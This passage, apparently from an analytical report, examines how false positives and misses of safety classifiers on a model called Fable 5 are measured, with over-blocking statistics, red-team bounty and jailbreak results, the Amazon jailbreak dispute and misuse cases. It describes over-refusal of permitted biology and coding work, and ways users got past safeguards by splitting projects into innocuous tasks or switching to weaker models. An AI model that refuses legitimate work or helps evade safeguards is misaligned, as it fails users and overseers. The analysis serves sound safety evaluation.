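Appeals can correct some mistaken bans, but they are a poor measure of how common those mistakes are. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024 and 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. That is about 4% of appeals and 0.14% of bans. Neither percentage is the rate of mistaken bans, because an innocent person may not appeal. The figures also cover every kind of policy violation.

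### What fallback costs users

After a flag in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, changing back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still part of the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

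The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user didn't write may trigger a flag. Someone who asks Fable to summarise a folder of documents could lose access to the stronger model because of a paragraph they have never read, and might not know what to edit.

For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic also bills requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears, but not those that its cyber classifiers block at that stage. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards by making it more expensive to find a classifier's boundary through trial and error. Anthropic says it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but a biology student whose question is blocked by mistake still pays. If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges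 separately for that answer, though it gives a credit to offset part of the cost of switching models.

### Comparing Fable with the weaker model

Comparing Fable 5 with Opus, the model users would otherwise have, is a good answer to the claim that the launch left them worse off. The main exceptions are people for whom the interruptions and charges outweigh the better answers, and they can select Opus from the start. But the average fallback rate can make the improvement look larger than it is, because the long, complex tasks where Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models is greatest also give the classifiers more chances to raise a false alarm.

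In the earlier example, each step of a 500-step task has a 0.1% chance of a false flag. If the work stays on Opus after the first flag, Fable completes about 79% of the steps on average. A user who notices the switch and changes back to Fable loses fewer steps, but someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may not notice until morning.

The weaker model has also changed since June. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and sends dual-use requests to Opus 5. A virologist who wants to avoid the wider biology gate now has to use an older model than the newest Opus. The comparison should also include other companies' models. If a rival answers the virologist's question better than Opus 5 does, the rival is the real alternative to Fable, and falling back to Opus is a bigger loss than a comparison of Anthropic's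 models alone would suggest.

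## Measuring and reducing false positives

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Calculating it requires knowing which requests were harmless, and sometimes nobody knows. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group of users whose activity looked close to work on a biological weapon. They had got round Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, so the company cut them off. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, so it can't say whether its suspicion was correct.

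Cases like this hardly affect the overall rate, because nearly all requests are harmless. A developer can therefore treat the share of all requests that the classifier blocks as a slight overestimate of the false-positive rate. It is harder to find out whose harmless requests are blocked.

### Traffic, question sets and complaints

The most realistic measurements come from running the classifier on customers' conversations and recording its decisions without acting on them, as Anthropic did for a month with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the developer can do this, so outsiders have to trust the result. The method also becomes less reliable once the classifier starts blocking people, because they adapt. If a biologist gives up on Fable and selects Opus from the start, their questions disappear from Fable's traffic, and the measured false-positive rate falls even though the classifier hasn't improved.

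Outsiders can put together a set of harmless questions and count how many the service blocks. Anyone can repeat the test or run it on another model for comparison. But the result depends on which questions the tester picks, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user is blocked. A developer could also train its classifier on a well-known set until those questions pass, without reducing false positives on other questions.

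Complaints from professionals show what kind of work gets blocked and how that affects them. They are poor evidence of how often legitimate work is blocked, because people who get an answer rarely write about it. The person complaining may also be wrong about the cause, since Anthropic's classifiers respond to files, search results and memories of earlier conversations as well as to the question.

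### What an average hides

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Such an average combines the rates for different groups of users, weighted by each group's share of sessions. Suppose biologists account for 1% of sessions, and the classifiers trigger in 90% of theirs but only 1% of everyone else's. The average is then:

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.9%

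The developer could truthfully report an average rate below 2% while biologists lost access to the stronger model in nine out of ten sessions. Eliminating every block outside biology would then cut that average by about half without helping the biologists.

A random sample of traffic contains too few people from any small profession to estimate reliably how often the classifier wrongly blocks them. Sharma and colleagues tested the first constitutional classifiers on 5,000 customer conversations. If 1% of a sample that size came from biologists, it would include 50 of their conversations. If the classifier wrongly blocked five of those, the true rate for biologists could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The developer therefore needs a separate, larger sample from each field.

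Counting by session also hides how often each user is affected. A chemist who loses access to Fable on every question and a novelist who loses it once in an afternoon each add one session to the total.

### Fable 5's biology blocks

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives after launch. A spokesperson said in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative", so that the safeguards would "block most queries tied to biology work".

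The blocks reached far beyond laboratory work. Claude switched to the less capable model when Business Insider's reporter asked basic questions about cancer, and when another journalist asked "What is protein?" Anthropic said in August that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which describes these cases better than "biology work" does.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal and unsigned test, gives some idea of how far the blocks extended. The tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions for language models. The tester sent each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

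| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked biology question was about natural selection in giraffes. A blocked chemistry question asked how many phases, such as solid and liquid, can exist together in a mixture of three components. A blocked medical question asked which senses depend on chemicals.

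The overall block rate of 36% is not very informative because it depends on the mix of subjects. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, it would have been 57%. The rates for individual subjects are more useful, but each is based on the first 15 questions in a list, which may not be typical of the subject. Fable blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasises, but if the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but this doesn't prove that the cyber classifier never blocks such questions. If the true block rate were 20%, about one in 28 sets of 15 questions would have no blocks.

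The report is undated, and its author warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error message. Users of the chat app would have received an answer from Opus instead. The tester points out that a single error can halt the whole job when someone uses Claude Code to run several copies of the model on it.

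Even with these limits, it is hard to explain why the classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions unless it was reacting to the subject itself. Each answer was only a letter, so the classifier had little to react to except the question. This agrees with Anthropic's account that the launch classifier separated biology from everything else. Whether the blocks count as false positives depends on the definition. The Fable 5.1 system card excludes anything the company meant to block, so by its definition the block on the giraffe question was probably not a false positive.

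### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the launch classifier with one trained on rewritten rules that described harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The company expected total fallbacks, including those for cybersecurity, to drop by about 67% on its chat service, Claude.ai, but by only about 7% on its developer platform. If the 85% reduction in biology fallbacks applied equally to both and nothing else changed, biology had caused about four-fifths of the fallbacks on Claude.ai (67 ÷ 85) but only about a twelfth on the developer platform (7 ÷ 85). So most of the people who benefited were chat users, many of them presumably asking about their health or homework, while programmers whose code had triggered the cyber classifier gained almost nothing.

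The 85% figure also doesn't show how the reduction varied among people who ask about biology. Suppose professional virologists and drug designers received 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks before the update, and still received all 10 afterwards because Anthropic continued to block their fields. Everyone else's fallbacks would have dropped from 90 to 5, or by 94%.

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the September model, says instead that the classifiers fire 85% less often for "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". This narrower wording would leave the effect on research requests unmeasured. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed the 85% reduction among the new release's improvements, but Fable 5 users had already had it since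 August.

The August announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks before and after the change, so readers can't tell how often biology users still lose the stronger model. An 85% fall could leave them with one fallback in 10 questions or one in 1,000. Anthropic also didn't publish the change in misses. It wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean that it catches 90% of such requests or 99%.

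Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from more accurate sorting and how much from letting more requests through. Anthropic says most of it came from more accurate sorting, and the rewritten rules make that believable. The company could demonstrate it by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing the difference in the percentage blocked. Publishing that would not show an attacker how to get past either classifier.

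### Vaccine researchers and the case for blocking more

The remaining blocks matter more to scientists than the ones Anthropic removed. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes a typical problem. After Lassa fever returned in Nigeria, the federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines against it. The researcher planned to use reverse vaccinology, which uses a virus's genetic sequence to find parts of the virus that the immune system could learn to recognise. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to guide them through the steps. The experience led them to ask whether a model could recognise good intentions when its safeguards restrict research meant to prevent disease.

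Testing several companies' models with the same project is a good way to study false positives, because the user and the need stay the same while the safeguards change. But one project is only anecdotal evidence. To estimate a false positive rate, researchers would have to collect many projects from working scientists, have specialists confirm that each is legitimate, and repeat every question several times.

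There is even less evidence from public health. The forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, started by pell, concerns a complaint about flagged questions on a vaccine against hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. After the flag, Claude offered to continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model. One reader objected that public health researchers openly discuss vaccine design methods in their papers. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the block was a mistake, because a model can adapt published methods to a particular virus and laboratory.

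Some biosecurity specialists think developers block too little. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, argues in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* that companies should restrict a broader range of biological information and provide it only to approved users. His proposal would block a larger number of harmless questions, and the burden on scientists would depend on how quickly and fairly they could get approval.

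OpenAI faced the same choice and, by one account, leaned towards fewer refusals. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because they wanted to avoid blocking health researchers. The investigation also found that some people who asked about biological weapons or poisons received step-by-step guides, which employees said even high-school biology students could follow. The summary doesn't establish that the executives' instruction led to those answers, but it does show why a company can't judge its safeguards only by complaints from blocked researchers, since people who get dangerous answers have every reason to keep quiet.

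### Secure code, code review and malware

Security workers objected to Fable 5 within days of its launch. In Franceschi-Bicchierai's TechCrunch article *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), security veteran Matt Suiche said that a request to write secure code led to a downgrade to Opus 4.8. Fable had apparently misclassified ordinary good programming practice as security work. The article also quotes another researcher's complaint on X that "even asking for a code review" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the article.

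If these accounts are accurate, the blocks they describe are clear false positives, even under the narrow definition. In July, Anthropic put secure coding in its benign category, where it treats most blocks as mistakes. Such blocks may also make software less safe, because if mentioning security leads to a weaker model, programmers have a reason to leave the word out.

Suiche suspected that the classifier reacted to any word associated with cybersecurity. The exam test is some evidence against this, because Fable blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, and such questions are full of those words. The classifier may react to security vocabulary mainly when the user also wants the model to write or examine code. The tester considered a similar explanation, that it targets code and practical tasks more than concepts. The complaints and the 15 questions are too little evidence to show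 which explanation is right, and Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier between the complaints and the test.

Malware analysts ran into blocks even before Fable. AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, wanted to study a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that had got into a release of a password manager's command-line tool. The worm searched victims' computers for login credentials, including those for Claude Code. The researcher asked Claude Code, then running Opus 4.7, what the worm looked for and where it sent the results, and received a policy violation notice. He applied for verification at noon, received it at 3:27 p.m., asked essentially the same question again and got a full technical explanation.

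This is better evidence than most complaints because the author asked the question twice and only his account status changed in between. It shows that the classifier caused the block and that the model itself would have answered. But he reconstructed the wording from memory, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

He also thinks the block was right, because the text alone couldn't show whether he was writing a tool to detect the worm or a new version of it. But Anthropic's later rules for Fable 5 class taking malware apart as benign, so the same refusal could count as a correct block in May and a false positive in July. Anyone who tracks the false-positive rate over time has to apply one set of rules to the whole period, or a change in the rules will look like a change in the classifier.

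### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The interruptions also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that month, it told Claude Code users to expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session.

Part of that reduction comes from a rule change. Anthropic began to let everyone search for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier no longer blocks requests that it was previously right to block under the company's rules. The rest comes from a classifier that Anthropic describes as more precise. The company doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from each. In the same announcement, it also claims "60% fewer false positives" and defines a false positive as a flag on benign content. But the system card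 for the same model uses a stricter definition, which excludes harmless content that the company meant to block. Under that definition, allowing vulnerability searches doesn't remove any false positives, so the reduction in false positives must be smaller than 60%.

Anthropic's 60% figure compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by then apparently included the stricter classifier that the company added after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak. That classifier flagged more harmless coding work than the launch version had, so some of the 60% reduction may only undo an increase from earlier in the summer.

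Requests for help with penetration testing, writing exploits or finding flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software, still go to an Opus model. The restriction on compiled programs has little effect on maintainers of open-source projects, who have the source code. It matters much more to people who check commercial software or medical-device firmware, because the manufacturer often keeps the source code secret.

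The November release, Fable 5.2, cut blocks again, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology compared with Fable 5.1. If the reductions multiply, cyber blocks would be at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of their level on Fable 5 in August, and biology blocks would be at 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, of their level at launch. These are rough guesses, because Anthropic measured the successive changes on different users and kinds of request. The earlier 85% reduction in biology blocks, for example, may cover only elementary questions. Like that figure, and for the same reason, these estimates can't show whether a virologist is any better off.

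### Testing the same model with and without the gate

Some blocks disrupt work more than others, so counting them doesn't measure the total disruption. A fallback on a simple question may not affect the user, while one in the middle of a long programming task may ruin it. Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, anyone with access to both can give them the same tasks and measure how much worse the gated version does.

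In one such comparison, from Anthropic's September announcement, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic left Fable's safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that they interrupted. These interruptions probably account for most of the five-point gap, though scores also vary by chance between runs. Some of the blocks may have been correct under Anthropic's rules, so the gap reflects the effect of all the blocks, not just the false positives.

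The older Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same test, while Opus 5, which Anthropic ranks as less capable, scored 52.3%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered both Fable models' scores but doesn't estimate by how much. A programmer whose work resembled these tasks would have done better with Opus 5.

On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, Anthropic gave both Fable models a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. The tasks are meant to represent everyday computer use, so harmless office work can evidently trigger a classifier too. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks this affected.

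Independent testers also had trouble with the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports one set of results in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% overall, slightly less than GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The article argues that no single score can describe a model with such classifiers. A score without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use, and a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. Testers can partly address this by publishing both scores, the date and the number of tasks the safeguards interrupted. But outsiders need access to Mythos to measure the score without the classifiers, and in September Anthropic offered that access only to vetted organisations in the United States.

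## Measuring what the classifiers miss

A harmful request that the classifier misses looks like any other answered request, so the developer can count it only after finding it some other way. A mistaken block is easier to notice because the developer's servers record it and it often annoys the user.

Reading a random sample of conversations is a reasonably good way to measure false positives but not misses. Suppose again that 10 in every 10 million requests are seriously harmful. Even if the classifier missed all of them, a reviewer who read 100,000 random requests would have only about a one in ten chance of finding one. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier works.

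A developer can instead compare two detectors. Suppose the offline monitors find 40 harmful exchanges in a month's records, and the live classifier blocked 36 of them. The classifier's recall appears to be 90%. But if both systems missed another 60 disguised exchanges, its true recall is 36%. The estimate is sound only if the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when one company builds both from similar rules.

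Most published figures therefore come from attacks that somebody staged.

### Fixed sets of attacks

The easiest test is to send the model a fixed set of attacks and count how many get a harmful answer. The result depends heavily on the attacks. Anthropic's first published classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues also tested an earlier prototype on a sample of prompts written by human attackers. 14% of these prompts succeeded against the ordinary model without classifiers. The input classifier alone reduced this to 2%, and the input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

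The prototype's 0.5% is much lower than 4.4% mainly because the attacks it faced were weaker. The human attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time. Compared with the same model without classifiers, the two systems stopped about 96% and 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

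An average per attempt also understates what a persistent person can achieve. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, someone who made 300 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. One answer is far from enough to make a weapon, but these odds are why developers also need to test their systems against people who keep trying and learn from each failure.

### Paying people to break in

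Anthropic tested the prototype this way through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues counted as active the 183 participants who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

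From usage logs and the participants' own reports, the researchers calculated an average of 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They usually describe the effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is the low end of that estimate.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. At full detail, no single report covered more than five questions, and the most successful participant covered six by combining several reports. One report at first seemed to succeed completely because of a fault in the surrounding software, which could keep sending text briefly after the classifier raised an alarm. A user would still have received that text, so testers need to attack the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

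Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success would be of limited use to a novice, because a weapons project needs many correct answers. In a model they describe as illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and so about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row. The model assumes that the steps are independent. A real attacker could ask again or get the missing answer from a textbook.

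The main weakness of the exercise is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial service. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74% and stopped more of the recorded attacks, but the participants had not designed their attacks against it.

Anthropic followed this with a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 13,960 people took part, and 339 of them got past at least one question. Those 339 spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

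In some ways, the demonstration was easier to attack than a real service. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them and investigated people who kept triggering them. But the time limit made the demonstration harder, because a real attacker could keep trying after a week.

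### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Developers often report how many hours testers spent without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers found one every 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 hours makes an average rate above about one per 330 hours unlikely, but it doesn't rule out lower rates.

Anthropic reported a search of roughly that length for Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* cites the company's statement that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the US government, the UK's AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing the two new models before launch without finding one.

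The testers' skill can matter more than the number of hours they spend. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI had developed a powerful automated attack method two months earlier. CNAS also reports, citing Anthropic's model card, that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours, and within days extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

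| When reported | What the testers attacked | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic's prototype classifiers | About 4,720 hours | None |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | One, plus a borderline case |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's combined probe and classifier | About 1,736 hours | None |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Up to six hours, by AISI | One |
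| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | None, according to Anthropic |

AISI's success against Fable 5 is compatible with Anthropic's claim if the jailbreak opened only a narrow range of behaviour. Sources also define "universal" differently. Sharma and colleagues required detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in one field, while CNAS uses the word for a method that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak happened at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed success shortly after launch, but Anthropic said the result was not a real jailbreak.

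Bounties also attract different people from those a developer fears. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to be strongly motivated to get round the safeguards. These criminals might earn far more than $15,000 from a working method and would have no reason to report it.

### The Amazon report

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how hard it is to judge a miss even after someone has reported it. Within days of the model's launch, researchers at Amazon got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS reports that officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies, and that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

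The export controls of 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend both models, were the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that the finding came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could match everything in Amazon's report, so Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work.

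Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives. On 26 June, the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

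The 99% figure measures recall against one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle unreported methods. The new classifier's security benefit is also doubtful if Anthropic's own tests are right. Blocked requests to Fable go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so the user can still get the information unless Opus's own safeguards intervene.

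### A scale for severity

A recall figure usually counts every miss equally, whether the model confirmed a familiar bug or wrote a new attack on a power grid. Anthropic has therefore proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a more detailed draft was published on 3 July.

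The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to reach a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale was not in use when the government acted, but the public accounts allow a rough assessment of the Amazon case.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | None, according to Anthropic's tests |
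| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | Uncertain, because it depends on how much prompting and retrying the technique needs |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Low if only Amazon had it, higher if several companies found it independently |

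Under Anthropic's published draft rules, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. On the company's evidence, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks would therefore be CJS-0. The government may have had other information, or it may have worried more that someone had bypassed the safeguards at all than about what the model produced.

The rating depends on what the tests compared. Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but that doesn't by itself show what the technique would have produced on harder code. If the technique had let users direct Fable's full ability at any program, it could have exposed flaws that no other public model can find, and the capability gain would have been large. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The most convincing check would be to try it on code where Mythos finds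 flaws and weaker models don't, and have someone outside the company confirm the result.

Because the rating compares a jailbreak with existing tools, it can also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing new because every scanner detects it. This kind of rating is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but a score may fall because other tools have improved rather than because the safeguards have.

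Adding the scores could produce odd rankings. A jailbreak that is easy and widely known but gives a small advantage might outrank one that gives a skilled group a great advantage through a secret, laborious method. Anthropic doesn't let assessors lower a rating below the calculated level, but they can raise it for reasons like this, such as when a narrow technique reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software.

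CNAS proposes four criteria for assessing a jailbreak: how universal it is, how dangerous the content is, how many people can obtain the method, and whether it works only for a single question or also for long tasks. The last matters for exploits because developing one may take an agent hours. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak, so that companies don't assess their own failures.

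Both schemes need people to report what they find. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the episode. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for not requiring a secrecy agreement and for letting researchers warn other affected companies, but notes that it pays nothing and has no equivalent for biological weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely, according to the article, so a company can't assume that jailbreaks are rare because it receives few reports.

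### Intent that is not in the text

Some harmful requests would get past even a classifier that nobody could jailbreak. Suppose 10,000 people send exactly the same question about a virus, and one of them wants to build a weapon. The classifier gives all 10,000 requests the same score, so any threshold the developer sets will either block them all or let them all through.

A harmful project can also consist entirely of ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development tasks across separate sessions. In another case, a buyer in Russia seeking goods with both civilian and military uses asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists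 of suppliers, and each request looked mundane.

Such projects are a problem for measurement as well as for the classifier. If the rules permit every request in a project, a classifier that allows them all has made no error and can have a recall of 100%, even though the attacker gets all the help they wanted. To count this kind of failure, evaluators have to count projects instead of messages.

Even the user may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science because their superiors had not told them the programme's overall aim. Even a classifier that could detect intent would find that such a scientist meant well.

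### What a review of whole accounts adds

Investigators can consider evidence that isn't in any single message, such as where a user connects from, which accounts belong together and the pattern in a month of questions. Anthropic's September report gives five examples from biology. The company banned the accounts. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

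In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A military institute was to carry out the research, though it appeared to be the work of civilian researchers. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, so by the usual measure it had worked. Only a follow-up investigation revealed a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve.

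In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. The classifiers reduced the help the researcher got but did not stop the project.

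In the other three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research's stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to describe certain toxins and proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic says it had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so these were not misses under its rules.

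Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable potential for both good and harm. The figure is not a count of weapons projects, and it cannot be used to calculate a miss rate because the number of similar efforts the search overlooked is unknown.

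Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to determine their intent. Such use is much easier to establish than a plan to make a weapon. But hiding one's location is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do so to use Claude at all, even to study a harmless plant.

Account reviews also miss things. The platform in the first case used a service that did not retain data, which hid the content of its users' requests. This helps explain Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which Zvi lists among Fable's drawbacks. The platform's operator returned within days of being banned, and later used other companies' models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse, where Anthropic could not observe them.

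The same limits apply to software. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those for which it had enough detail. These accounts are useful evidence of what detected attackers do, but attackers who avoid detection may behave differently.

### Reasons to doubt the September report

Outsiders cannot check most of the biology cases because Anthropic withheld identifying details. The company says that naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributes the anonymity partly to the company's uncertainty about the scientists' aims. Both are fair reasons for withholding the details, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the research was worrying.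 An independent biologist with access to the records might consider some of it routine.

A sceptic can also question how much Claude contributed. Having Claude draft a grant application saves time, but the researchers were already trained, and some apparently had the laboratories and the viruses. Even Anthropic does not treat the cases as signs of an imminent threat. The report is stronger evidence that scientists at state institutions want to use American models than that these models have made a weapon more likely.

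The report is also poor evidence about Fable's classifiers. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse it describes involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Fable's safeguards may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

Anthropic concludes from its five cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This conclusion is supported by the fact that evidence of a user's intent has to come from outside the conversation. But Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells access to these models and decides who qualifies. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models undergo review for severe national security risks. Reviewers with access to the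 underlying records could also test whether the five cases support Anthropic's conclusion.

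## Giving verified professionals access

A classifier can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker who sends the same request, but a developer can also check who is asking. A passport, a post at a laboratory or a contract to test a bank's network makes a harmful purpose less likely, so the developer can relax the restrictions for people who supply such proof. Developers call this trusted or verified access.

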